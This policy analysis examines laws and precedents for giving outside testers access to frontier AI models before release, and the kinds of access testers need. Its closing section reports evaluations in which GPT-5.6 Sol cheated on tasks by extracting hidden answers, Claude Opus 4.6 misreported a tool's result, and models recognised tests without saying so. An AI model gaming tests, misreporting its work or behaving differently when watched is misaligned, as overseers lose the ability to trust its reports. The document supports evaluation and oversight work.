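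Article 92 is much less useful before release. The AI Act generally covers models once a company has placed them on the EU market, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before then. A company that finished a new model in California and used it only internally would have a strong argument that the Commission could not demand access to it.

However, if a company already sells a model in Europe and is preparing an update based on the same training run, the Commission could claim that the update is part of a model it may evaluate. Its guidelines of July 2025 treat a model's life as starting with its main training run and the provider's later development of it as part of the same model. The argument is weaker for a wholly new model, and guidelines do not bind the courts, so a government that wanted reliable testing before release would be unwise to depend on it.

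Article 92 also does not provide for regular evaluations. The Commission has to decide that it needs an evaluation, consult a board of national representatives and send a reasoned request. This process is reasonable for investigating a company under suspicion, but too slow and irregular for checking every important release.

#### The code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to testing before release. The Commission published it in July 2025 as a way for companies to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

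Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. A company may skip the outside evaluation for a given risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through a full assessment, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and could not appoint any.

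The first exemption seems reasonable because repeating a full biological evaluation would be wasteful for a small update that is no better at biology. But the developer is the first to decide whether the new model is similar enough, and that judgement is most likely to go wrong when the model has gained an ability that nobody thought to look for. The second exemption also seems reasonable, since a company can't hire qualified evaluators if none are available. But there are too few of them, so the exemption could become routine. A company might also make its contract so unattractive that nobody suitable applies.

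Under the code, the company appoints the evaluators, and they have no right to demand access. The code also leaves open what appropriate access means in practice. The Commission could not fine a signatory simply for breaking this voluntary promise, but it could investigate whether the company had broken Article 55 of the AI Act. That article requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them and to reduce systemic risks. It also binds Meta, although Meta can try to show that it complies in some other way. This legal duty makes the code firmer than an ordinary voluntary agreement.

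### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while giving government bodies ways to verify what the companies claim. The law applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and most of its heavier duties apply to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

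A large developer must publish a safety plan, and it must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model. It must also report serious incidents and send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using its models internally. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 deals with outside testing mainly through reporting requirements. A developer's safety plan must explain how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and its report on each model must state how far they were involved. A company that gave outside testers no access could truthfully report that no third party had taken part. That disclosure could embarrass the company, but SB 53 could not force it to grant access. The law also provides for a public computing cluster, CalCompute.

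Singer and colleagues report that New York, with its RAISE Act, and Illinois, with SB 315, have followed California's broad approach. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires safety plans and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The penalty can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Laws like these give officials much better information about what companies do, and a legislature could later use it to decide which models need outside tests. The laws were not designed to bring unreleased models into a government laboratory.

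Two other Californian bills, both from 2025, would work differently. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it, would let approved private organisations certify AI developers and would give certified developers some protection if people harmed by their models sued them. A company that refused to let a certifier in would go without that protection, which could matter more to a company that fears lawsuits than to one that expects to win them. AB 1405, from Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would set up a register of AI auditors. As introduced, neither bill would compel a developer to hand over an unreleased model. Both belonged to a two-year session that ended in November 2026, so either would have to start again if it had not become law by then.

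State laws also face a challenge from the federal government. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that a December 2025 executive order directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Technology companies argue that developers need one national rule. Their argument is sound where two states require the same information in incompatible forms, but it is weaker as long as Congress has not passed such a rule. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on 2 December that there was still no comprehensive federal law.

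### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and places heavier duties on bigger companies.

A developer counts as "large" if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It would have to publish a safety plan and hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had followed the plan. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for these plans, which would make it harder for a company to pass its audit by promising very little.

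A "very large" developer, one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The annual auditor checks whether the company followed its plan, while the licensed verifier judges whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough. The verifier would report at least every six months to the company and the department at the same time, so the company would have no chance to soften a draft before officials saw it.

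The company would have to give its verifier timely access to records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary for the assessment. The bill doesn't define "systems", but the word probably includes unreleased models, because the assessment would have to cover risks from the company's internal use of its models. If the company limited the verifier's access in any important way, the verifier would have to describe the limits in its report.

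This right of access would be stronger than anything in SB 53, but it would not guarantee testing before release. No clause requires a developer to give the government an unreleased model, and the developer can launch a model without waiting for the verifier's opinion.

Suppose a verifier files its report on 1 January and the company releases a new model on 15 January. The next regular report might not arrive until 1 July, when customers would have been using the model for five and a half months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about two months apart, so both releases could have fallen between two reports.

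The bill partly protects against this. A verifier that concludes that a model's new abilities have undermined an earlier finding must report it within seven days. The Commerce Department could also order an extra assessment after an incident or a substantial change to a model. Both measures depend on someone noticing the new model in time. A verifier that monitored the company every week might notice it, but one that visited twice a year probably would not.

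A company that refused access could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, and a court could order it to comply. The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for defying the order. But refusing to admit a verifier would not in itself justify a suspension, because the secretary would need grounds to believe that the danger was present or impending. A verifier without access might be unable to provide those grounds.

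Under these thresholds, a new company that had spent $12 billion on AI but earned only $2 billion would need an annual auditor but not a licensed verifier, however dangerous its model was. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. If better methods let companies train equally capable models with less computing power, some of those models would fall outside the law, and only Congress could bring them back in.

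#### A bill in flux

The July text may never come to a vote. In September, the bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her version would reportedly add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new AI models.

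The biggest change concerns state law. The July text would stop states from placing new duties on developers in several areas, including outside evaluation, and it specifically lists requirements to provide access to a model or its weights. A state could therefore have lost the power to require access that the federal bill itself did not guarantee. Trahan's 19 November outline would let more protective state laws survive, but Broadband Breakfast notes that she had not released the full text. For anyone drafting a state law on access, the July clause on state law is the most important part of the bill to follow.

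### Being audited and handing over a model

A law that requires audits is different from one that requires testing, though the two are easily confused because both send outsiders into the company. Suppose a developer promises to check every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. An auditor can find out whether staff ran the check, whether managers saw the results and whether they followed their own rules. A tester with access to the model can run a different check and may discover that the company's was too easy.

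A company with a dangerous model could pass an honest audit if its plan was poor or its own tests missed something. It could also do well in an outside test and fail an audit, perhaps because its staff had protected the weights badly. So a legislature that cares about both problems needs to require both audits and outside testing. An audit duty can lead to testing if the auditor may use the model, as the FRONTIER Act's wording probably allows, but a drafter who wants that result should state it in the law.

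Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before first releasing them, and again before releasing substantially modified versions. Developers would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so the bill covers more dangers than Trump's executive order.

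The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, so a company that handed over a finished model on 1 March could wait until 30 April. The company would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This protects developers from waiting indefinitely, but an agency without enough staff could let a dangerous model through by failing to finish in time.

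Gottheimer argues that private testers can help but lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. He is right about clearances, since most private testers could not see a classified benchmark. The government's advantage in capacity is less clear, because CAISI's budget is only about $10 million and nobody knows how many people the NSA would assign to the work. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks into foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones, and a model that finds new ways to break in might be useful to it. A bill that relied on the NSA could reduce this problem by giving a civilian agency the same access and letting it publish its own findings.

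A power to stop a model does not give testers access to it before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes H.R. 9917, under which the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after an incident. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. It might therefore not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which began inside a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. Lieu is also drafting a separate bill on testing and auditing. Without access, officials with a shutdown power may learn that they need it only after something has gone wrong. The US government has already used export controls to restrict a released model, but that did not give testers earlier access either.

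### Making a refusal expensive enough

How well a legal duty works depends on the penalty for breaking it. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so a fine of $1 million a day for refusing a verifier under the FRONTIER Act would cost it less than 2% of its daily revenue. It might be willing to pay that to launch a month before a rival. The maximum fine under the AI Act for the same developer would be $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue, which would be much harder to treat as a business expense.

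The size of the fine matters less if a court can order the company to comply, because defying a judge can bring much heavier penalties and put executives personally at risk. But courts take time, and a model may be on sale before a hearing. The simplest way to enforce testing before release is to bar a company from releasing a covered model until it has provided access for the required period. Officials would only have to confirm that they had received the model, not approve it.

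Such a rule needs a definite starting point. "Before release" is unclear when a company lets its own staff use a model first, then a few banks, and then the public. A better rule would start the testing period when the developer gives testers a working version, and forbid anyone outside the company from using the model until the period ends, except for testing. The FRONTIER Act is a useful precedent because it does not count giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation as deployment. Internal use would need a separate trigger, such as when staff start to rely on the model for their ordinary work.

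A government's next step should depend on the laws and testers it already has. The European Commission can already evaluate models and impose large fines, so the EU could amend Article 92 of the AI Act to cover models that a provider plans to place on the market. The amendment would be short, but the European Parliament and the member states would have to approve it. Britain has the most experienced testers but no statutory duty for them to rely on, so it could write its existing practice into law. An American state could add a testing duty to a law like SB 53, but Congress might later override it.

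Bills that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. If President Trump vetoed a compulsory scheme and every member voted, overriding him would take at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Until a bill has that support or the president's signature, American testers will have to rely on agreements. They should try to secure agreements that specify the length of access, the version of the model and the right to publish.

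## Learning from compulsory access rules in other sectors

Governments have long forced companies to open their records, products and scarce capacity to outsiders, so drafters of a law on AI access have working examples to study. Rules on platform data, banks, drugs and seeds provide for inspection or research, so they most resemble rules for testing a model. Those on airport slots and essential facilities govern capacity that rivals also want, which makes them more relevant to computing power.

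| Case | Who qualifies | How the owner may object | Deadline | How disputes end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform data, EU | Researchers vetted by a national regulator | Within 15 days, on two grounds | 80 working days for the regulator's decision | Optional mediation, or court |
| Large banks, US | Government examiners | It can appeal findings but cannot refuse entry | Full examination at least once a year | Appeal within the agency |
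| New drugs, US | Government reviewers | It can contest a refusal but cannot avoid the review | 6 or 10 months, usually after a 60-day filing period | New application, appeal, hearing or court |
| Genetically modified seed, US | Scientists at institutions that have an agreement | It can decline to sign, or exclude topics | None | Negotiation |
| Airport slots, EU | Airlines, with a share for newcomers | An airline keeps slots that it uses enough | Two scheduling rounds a year | Complaint to a committee, then possible mediation |
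| Essential facilities, US and EU | Businesses shut out by a dominant company | It can give objective reasons, such as security | None | Competition authority or court |

### Platform data in the European Union

Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets researchers obtain data that large online platforms keep private. It covers about 25 services with more than 45 million users each in the EU. ChatGPT recently became one of them, classed as a search engine, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which reports a conference talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller.

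The text of the article, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) set out the procedure:

1. A researcher applies to the regulator in the country where the platform is based, which is usually Ireland. She may also apply through her own country's regulator, but the Irish one still decides.
2. The regulator checks that she belongs to a research organisation, has no commercial interest in the project, discloses her funding and can protect the data. She must need the data to study "systemic risks", such as threats to elections, and promise to publish her results free of charge.
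3. If she qualifies, the regulator sends the platform a request that fixes the start date, the end date and the means of access.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It may argue only that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information. It must also propose another way to meet the request.
5. The regulator decides within 15 days. A platform that still disagrees can ask for mediation at its own expense, but the regulator need not take part. Either side can go to court at any time.

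Under the delegated regulation, the commercial value of the data does not automatically justify refusing access, though it can justify stricter security. If the regulator requires researchers to work in a secure environment, the operator must log what they do and give them enough computing power for the project. A law on AI access could copy the computing power requirement almost word for word.

The procedure is slow even if everyone meets the deadlines. The regulator has 80 working days to decide and can extend this if it gives reasons. The platform's objection and the reply can add 30 days, and mediation can add up to 65 working days. The total is about 33 weeks, or nearly eight months, without any extension or court case. That is far longer than the gap between OpenAI's two Astra releases.

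The results have been poor so far. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe applying for TikTok data on the day the portal opened in October 2025, to study paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator rejected the application in February 2026 because it failed five of the seven criteria. They had not proved that they worked at universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority. They had prepared the application much like a grant proposal, and concluded that it should have been a legal filing with support from their universities' lawyers and security staff.

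Researchers have submitted fewer applications than expected. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran reports that 103 researchers told the Irish regulator they planned to submit 602 applications in the first year. By 19 May 2026, regulators across the EU had received 49, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In mid-September, Weller reported that regulators had not approved any. New systems often start slowly, so the procedure may still work, but it has yet to produce any research.

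A separate rule, Article 40(12), covers publicly visible data that researchers need to collect in bulk. Under this rule, the platform decides who qualifies. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that X accepted only 4.7% of requests. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, and *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) puts the part for obstructing researchers at €40 million. The Commission also concluded that taking more than two months to handle a request is an unlawful delay, according to *Digital Services Act* by the German outlet netzpolitik.org.

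Researchers can also enforce this right themselves. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, access to public data until the end of June so it could study the Hungarian elections. The group had lost an earlier case about German elections because it waited too long to sue. For outside testers with a few weeks before a release, a right to sue would help only if a court could act within days.

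Even a cooperative platform may provide incomplete data. Stravato Emes cites studies in which research tools left out about half of what Instagram showed users in its Explore feed and a quarter of the videos in TikTok's main feed. AI testers similarly need a way to check that their version of a model matches the one that customers get.

Regulators have had more success when they demand information for themselves. In February 2026, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, ordered Meta, TikTok and X to provide data on content moderation. The companies objected that the order was too broad and costly, but the High Court ruled against them on 30 October, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog*.

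The DSA is the closest of the six cases to research access for AI, and now that it covers ChatGPT, researchers could use it to request some of OpenAI's data. The delegated regulation mentions data from tests of new features before their launch. But the DSA only gives researchers data about a service, and does not let them run their own tests on an unreleased model. Delay is also a bigger problem for testers, who would miss the release if they got a model eight months late, than for historians and social scientists, who can still use old platform data.

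### Resident examiners in large banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, stations teams of examiners at the largest ones. Federal law allows them to examine all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. Obstructing an examination is punishable by up to five years in prison. These examiners are the nearest precedent for embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside an AI developer with nearly the same access as its staff. Anthropic has compared METR's role to bank supervision.

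A bank can appeal its examiners' conclusions, and a 1994 law requires each agency to run an independent appeals process and protect banks from retaliation for using it. This lets banks challenge a finding without delaying the examination. In AI, a developer could dispute a tester's conclusions after the test instead of bargaining over access beforehand.

There is decent evidence that close supervision makes banks safer. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, compared similar banks that received different amounts of attention from the Federal Reserve. The largest banks in each of its 12 districts get more attention, so the amount a bank receives depends partly on the size of the other banks in its district. Banks that received more attention had less risky loans and steadier results, and they did not grow more slowly.

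But examiners can miss things, even with excellent access. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on complex trades, even though about 65 OCC examiners worked at the bank. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had left information about the trades out of its regular reports and that the OCC had not properly followed up repeated breaches of risk limits.

Examiners may also find problems that nobody fixes. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors about its safety and soundness, roughly three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. An AI law that gives evaluators access should also specify who must respond to their findings, and by when.

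Examiners who spend years at one bank may start to see things as its managers do. Senior examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they recently oversaw. Brundage and colleagues want similar waiting periods for AI auditors, both when they join a developer and when they leave one. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who move between developers could also unintentionally take one company's technical know-how to a rival. Bank examiners learn their banks' secrets too, but a rival could probably use a clever training method more easily than a list of bad loans.

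The comparison between bank examination and AI testing is weakest on publication. Bank examiners keep their findings confidential, and banks are not allowed to publish their own ratings. One reason is that news of a bad rating could make depositors rush to withdraw, which might ruin a bank that could have recovered. A bad test result could lose an AI developer customers, but it would not cause a bank run. There are still good reasons to withhold a working method of attack or a trade secret, but they justify removing only those parts of a report.

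Bank examiners can also be effective without publishing their findings because their agencies can order a bank to change, fine it or, in extreme cases, close it. Outside AI testers usually have no such powers, and publication may be the only pressure they can apply. A law that required testers to keep the same secrecy without giving them similar powers would leave them with very little influence.

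### Deadlines and fees in drug review

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it as safe and effective. By the early 1990s, companies were complaining of long waits, and the agency was short of reviewers. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which lets the FDA charge companies for reviews. In return, the agency commits to deadlines, which it renegotiates with the industry every five years.

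Suppose a company applies for approval of a novel drug on 1 January 2027. The FDA first has 60 days to check that the application is complete enough to review, so the review period starts on 2 March. The agency would then aim to decide within ten months under standard review, by 2 January 2028, or within six months under priority review, by 2 September 2027. Priority review is for drugs that would significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition, so the expected benefit to patients determines which drugs get the shorter deadline.

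The FDA aims to meet these deadlines 90% of the time. If a company submits major new information during the review, the agency can extend the deadline by three months. If the FDA decides against approval, it sends a letter listing the problems, which the company can fix before applying again. The company can also appeal to more senior officials, ask for a hearing and eventually go to court.

The reform made reviews much faster. Congress's auditors reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The fees and deadlines were introduced together, so their effects are hard to separate, but the deadlines would probably have achieved much less without the fees to pay for extra reviewers.

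Deadlines for drug review may have reduced safety. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, including withdrawal from the market. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers published corrections but stood by their main finding. It is plausible that officials approve doubtful cases when time is short, and AI testers with a strict deadline would face the same temptation.

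Drug companies also pay a lot for faster review. To encourage work on neglected diseases, Congress created vouchers that entitle a company to priority review of another drug. Companies can sell these vouchers, often for around $100 million. Priority review saves four months, so buyers have in effect paid about $25 million for each month saved. AI developers would probably also fight hard over their place in a queue, so the rules for priority need to be clear before the first dispute.

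The FDA's fees are worth copying. In the 2025 financial year, it charged about $4.3 million for an application that included clinical data. If AI developers released 20 major models a year and paid $1 million for each review, they would raise $20 million, about twice CAISI's budget for 2026. Paying a government body also avoids one problem with commercial audits, because a company can't switch to a more lenient reviewer. But an agency that gets most of its money from an industry may still become too eager to please it.

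Drug review and AI testing differ mainly in what happens when the deadline passes. A drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, so reviewers can keep working past the deadline, though the delay costs the company sales and may keep patients waiting for a good treatment. Under most proposals for AI, the developer could release the model when time ran out, and the public would bear the risk of an unfinished test. AI testers therefore need a deadline long enough to complete the most important tests.

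Drug review also relies on decades of experience with clinical trials, and the drug stays the same after approval. AI testers' methods are much less established, and developers often change their models. These differences currently make it hard to justify giving testers the FDA's power to refuse approval, but they are no reason to deny testers access.

### Research bans in seed licences

In February 2009, 26 American scientists who studied corn insects complained to the Environmental Protection Agency about the companies that sold genetically modified seed. To buy the seed, farmers and researchers had to sign an agreement that forbade research on it. The scientists wrote that they could not legally do independent research on many important questions, such as whether insects were becoming resistant to the crops. They withheld their names because they feared the companies would cut them off.

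The complaint led to contracts rather than a new law. Later in 2009, the American Seed Trade Association published principles for research on seeds already on sale. Companies then signed broad agreements with universities that let scientists study things like yields, pests and environmental effects, and publish their results, without asking permission for every experiment. The agreements generally did not allow them to breed new plants from the seed or work out its genetic make-up.

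Scientists later published unwelcome findings. In 2011 Aaron Gassmann and colleagues at Iowa State University reported that western corn rootworms in some Iowa fields had evolved resistance to one of Monsanto's modified corn types. Resistance was the kind of question the 26 scientists had worried about. The study does not prove that the agreements worked, because Gassmann's team collected the insects in 2009 and might have managed the research anyway.

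The agreements have weaknesses. A university without one has no right to do the research, and a company can refuse to sign or renew. Companies have no deadline to answer, and no independent body settles disputes. But an agreement that covers a whole university saves each scientist from negotiating alone, which would have helped the applicants for TikTok data.

AI developers often forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, but safety researchers may have to bypass them. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors", legal protections for people who do such research in good faith. The seed agreements are a useful template for these protections, particularly for AI models already on sale.

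Permission to do research is much less useful before release. Anyone could buy modified corn in 2009, so the contract was the main obstacle to research. Permission to study an unreleased AI model is worthless without a connection to the developer's servers. The seed principles also did not cover seeds still in development, and the equivalent stage in AI, before release, is the one that matters most.

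### Airport slots

Some European airports don't have enough runway and terminal capacity for all the flights airlines want to operate. Under EU Regulation 95/93, an independent coordinator at each of these airports gives out slots, which are permissions to land or take off at a particular time. An airline that uses a series of slots at least 80% of the time can keep it for the same season the next year. For a weekly slot over a 30-week season, that means at least 24 uses.

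New airport slots and those that airlines lose or give up go into a pool, and newcomers have first claim on half of it. If the coordinator can't meet a request, it must explain why and offer the nearest available time. An airline that objects can complain to a committee, which has a month to suggest a solution. If that fails, the government can arrange mediation.

The system allocates thousands of slots twice a year without a lawsuit over each one, but it helps established airlines much more than newcomers. At an airport with 1,000 slots a day, of which only 20 return to the pool, newcomers would have first claim on ten, or 1% of the total. An airline also generally stops counting as a newcomer once it would have five slots at the airport on a given day. Four slots allow two arrivals and two departures, too few to seriously challenge a large airline. The European Commission proposed a wider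 definition in 2011 so that newcomers could grow.

A free airport slot can also become valuable property if an airline has the right to keep it indefinitely. In 2016 Oman Air reportedly paid $75 million for a pair of slots at Heathrow. A public computing centre could make the same mistake if it renewed research groups' shares each year because they had used them the year before.

The 80% rule can also encourage waste. The EU suspended it when the pandemic cut air travel in 2020, then brought it back with a lower threshold. Lufthansa said that it would still have to operate 18,000 unnecessary flights in the winter of 2021–22 to protect its slots, though the Commission disputed this. Researchers about to lose unused computing time could similarly run pointless jobs. The slot rules partly avoid this by letting airlines return slots before a set date without a penalty, and a computing centre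 could let researchers return time in the same way.

Computing time is like an airport slot because nobody can save it for later. If a chip is idle on Tuesday, that day's computing time is lost, so it makes sense to reassign time that a project won't use. The comparison fits public supercomputers best because their owners already have to share them, whereas private cloud companies have no such general duty.

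An unreleased model differs from an airport landing slot because it has no substitute. An airline that wanted to land at 9:00 can usually accept 9:20. A tester who wanted to examine GPT-6.2 Astra would learn little about it from an older model, even with twice as much time. But several testers can use copies of a model at once, so a developer with enough chips does not have to choose between testers as an airport chooses between airlines.

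### Essential facilities

Competition law sometimes forces a dominant company to share something that a rival cannot do without. In 1974 the telephone company MCI sued AT&T, which had refused to connect MCI's long-distance service to its local networks. A federal appeals court ruled in 1983, in *MCI v. AT&T*, that a company in MCI's position had to prove four things:

- A monopolist controls the essential facility.
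- A competitor cannot reasonably build its own.
- The monopolist has refused to let the competitor use it.
- It is feasible for the monopolist to share it.

MCI met the test for the local networks, but waited nine years for that ruling. The US Supreme Court later made similar claims harder to win. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), it noted that it had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine and held that the doctrine serves no purpose where a regulator can already order sharing. A law that let American officials order access to computing power could therefore weaken a company's claim to that access under competition law.

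The EU's Court of Justice set a demanding test for compulsory access in *Bronner* (1998), a case about an Austrian newspaper that wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. Dirkzwager's *Platforms of dominant companies and mandatory interoperability* lists three conditions: the refusal must be likely to eliminate all competition from the company seeking access, it must have no objective justification, and access must be indispensable, with no real or potential substitute. The newspaper was unlikely to pass because it could have used the post or kiosks.

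The court took a softer line on digital platforms in February 2025. SCL's *CJEU rules that a dominant undertaking’s refusal to ensure that its platform* (2025) explains that the energy company Enel wanted its app for finding charging stations to work with Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, and the Italian competition authority fined it more than €102 million.

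The court held that such a refusal could be unlawful even if Enel could compete without Android Auto, because Google had built the platform for other companies to use. According to Clifford Chance's *EU's Highest Court in Android Auto* (2025), a dominant company may have to develop the missing connection, for appropriate payment, unless it has good security or technical reasons to refuse. But Ashurst's *Does the Essential Facilities Doctrine stand after the Android Auto ruling?* points out that the authorities must still show that the refusal could harm competition.

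Other companies build products on an AI developer's public API, as they do on Android Auto. An unreleased model is more like the newspaper's delivery network, because the developer has so far kept it for its own use. A court would therefore probably be more willing to order access to the API than to the model. The developer could also argue that access would endanger its security. This argument would be much more serious for a model that is good at hacking than for an app that finds charging stations.

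Testers face two bigger obstacles. First, at least five companies have frontier-scale computing power, so it may be hard to prove that any of them is dominant. Second, competition law protects competition, and a university or non-profit tester usually doesn't want to compete with the developer. A commercial auditor might claim that a developer had shut it out of the market for audits, but this argument would be new and uncertain.

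Even a tester with a good case might win access too late for it to be useful. Enel launched its app in 2018 and the court ruled in 2025, by which time any AI model from the start of the dispute would have been obsolete. Competition law may help a company that needs computing power for years, but it is a poor way to get a model tested before release.

### Features worth copying

None of these regimes is a complete success, but bank examination and drug review reliably give outsiders access, and slot coordination reliably allocates capacity. They share several features that a law on AI access could use.

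**Someone other than the owner should decide who gets access.** An owner left to decide may refuse most requests, as X did when it accepted fewer than one in twenty. The owner should still be able to object, but only on a short list of grounds, and it should have to suggest an alternative, as platforms must under the DSA.

**The owner needs something that depends on granting access.** A bank needs its charter, a drug company needs approval and an airline needs somewhere to land, so these companies have little to gain from stalling. An AI developer has no equivalent need unless the law makes access a condition of release.

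Bank examiners, drug reviewers and slot coordinators have permanent jobs and already know the rules, while each applicant for platform data has to start from scratch. An AI law could approve testing organisations for two or three years at a time. An 80-day check would then be a minor delay, but repeating it before each test would take longer than most testing windows.

**Everyone knows in advance what happens if someone misses a deadline or a target.** An unapproved drug stays off the market, and an underused airport slot goes back into the pool. But if an EU regulator needs more than 80 working days for a data request, the researcher only gets an explanation and a new date. A sensible rule for AI would delay the release by one day for each day the developer is late in providing the model. If the testers are late, the developer should be free to release the model unless testing has already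 revealed a serious danger.

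## Setting how deep and how long the testing goes

A deadline for handing over a model is of little use unless the law also specifies what the developer must provide. Charnock and colleagues divide this into access to the model, information about it, and time. A rule has to specify all three, because too little of one can make a test nearly worthless even if the company is generous with another. For example, a tester who can inspect every part of a model won't get much done in three days, and even two months won't help much if the model refuses every dangerous request and she can't get around the refusals.

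More access makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability or to report a danger that isn't real. Missing a danger is usually worse, but a false alarm can delay a launch needlessly and make people less likely to believe the next warning.

### What each kind of access adds

A tester who wants to know whether a model could help someone grow a dangerous virus learns little if the model refuses her questions. A version with reduced safeguards would answer them, so she could grade the answers. If she can also switch the developer's filters on and off, she can find out whether the model or a filter stopped each request. This matters because an attacker who gets past the filter may find that the model does not refuse.

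Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading it can show whether a model failed because it lacked the knowledge, decided not to help or misread the question. It can also help testers notice cheating. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw reasoning. On METR's software tasks, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

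METR measures tasks by how long they take a human, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither number reliable, but a tester who saw only the final scores might have reported the larger one and raised a false alarm.

Log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word, reduce errors due to chance. If a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly 30% of the time, a tester can use them to read that figure from a single query instead of asking the question hundreds of times. Log-probabilities help much less with a long task, such as breaking into a network, because success depends on thousands of words and actions in a row.

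A model that has learned to refuse requests or withhold information often stops doing so after a little fine-tuning, so testers who can fine-tune it can better judge its full capabilities. They can also find out what customers could do with the model if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service.

Activations are the numbers inside a model as it processes text. Testers can look for patterns in them that accompany, for example, lying or suspicion of being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gives an example of how this can prevent a false alarm. A software tool gave the model the wrong answer to a maths problem, 492, but the model reported that the tool had given the correct answer, 491. This looked like a lie, but Anthropic traced the computation and found that the model had already worked out the right answer, which had outweighed the tool's.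 Other internal signals suggested that the model then recognised its report as misleading, so the error was not entirely innocent. But an outsider with only the transcript could not have told whether the model had planned to deceive or had become confused.

Examining a model's activations can also correct a false impression of safety. A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would with customers. UK AISI found that Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models. Judged by its visible reasoning alone, it would have seemed less aware of tests. But when UK AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was a test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, more often than either earlier model. Anthropic's own investigations also found that Opus 4.6 was often aware of being tested without mentioning it.

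With full white-box access, testers can also write their own rule for what fine-tuning rewards. This lets them search directly for a hidden behaviour instead of hoping the right question reveals it.

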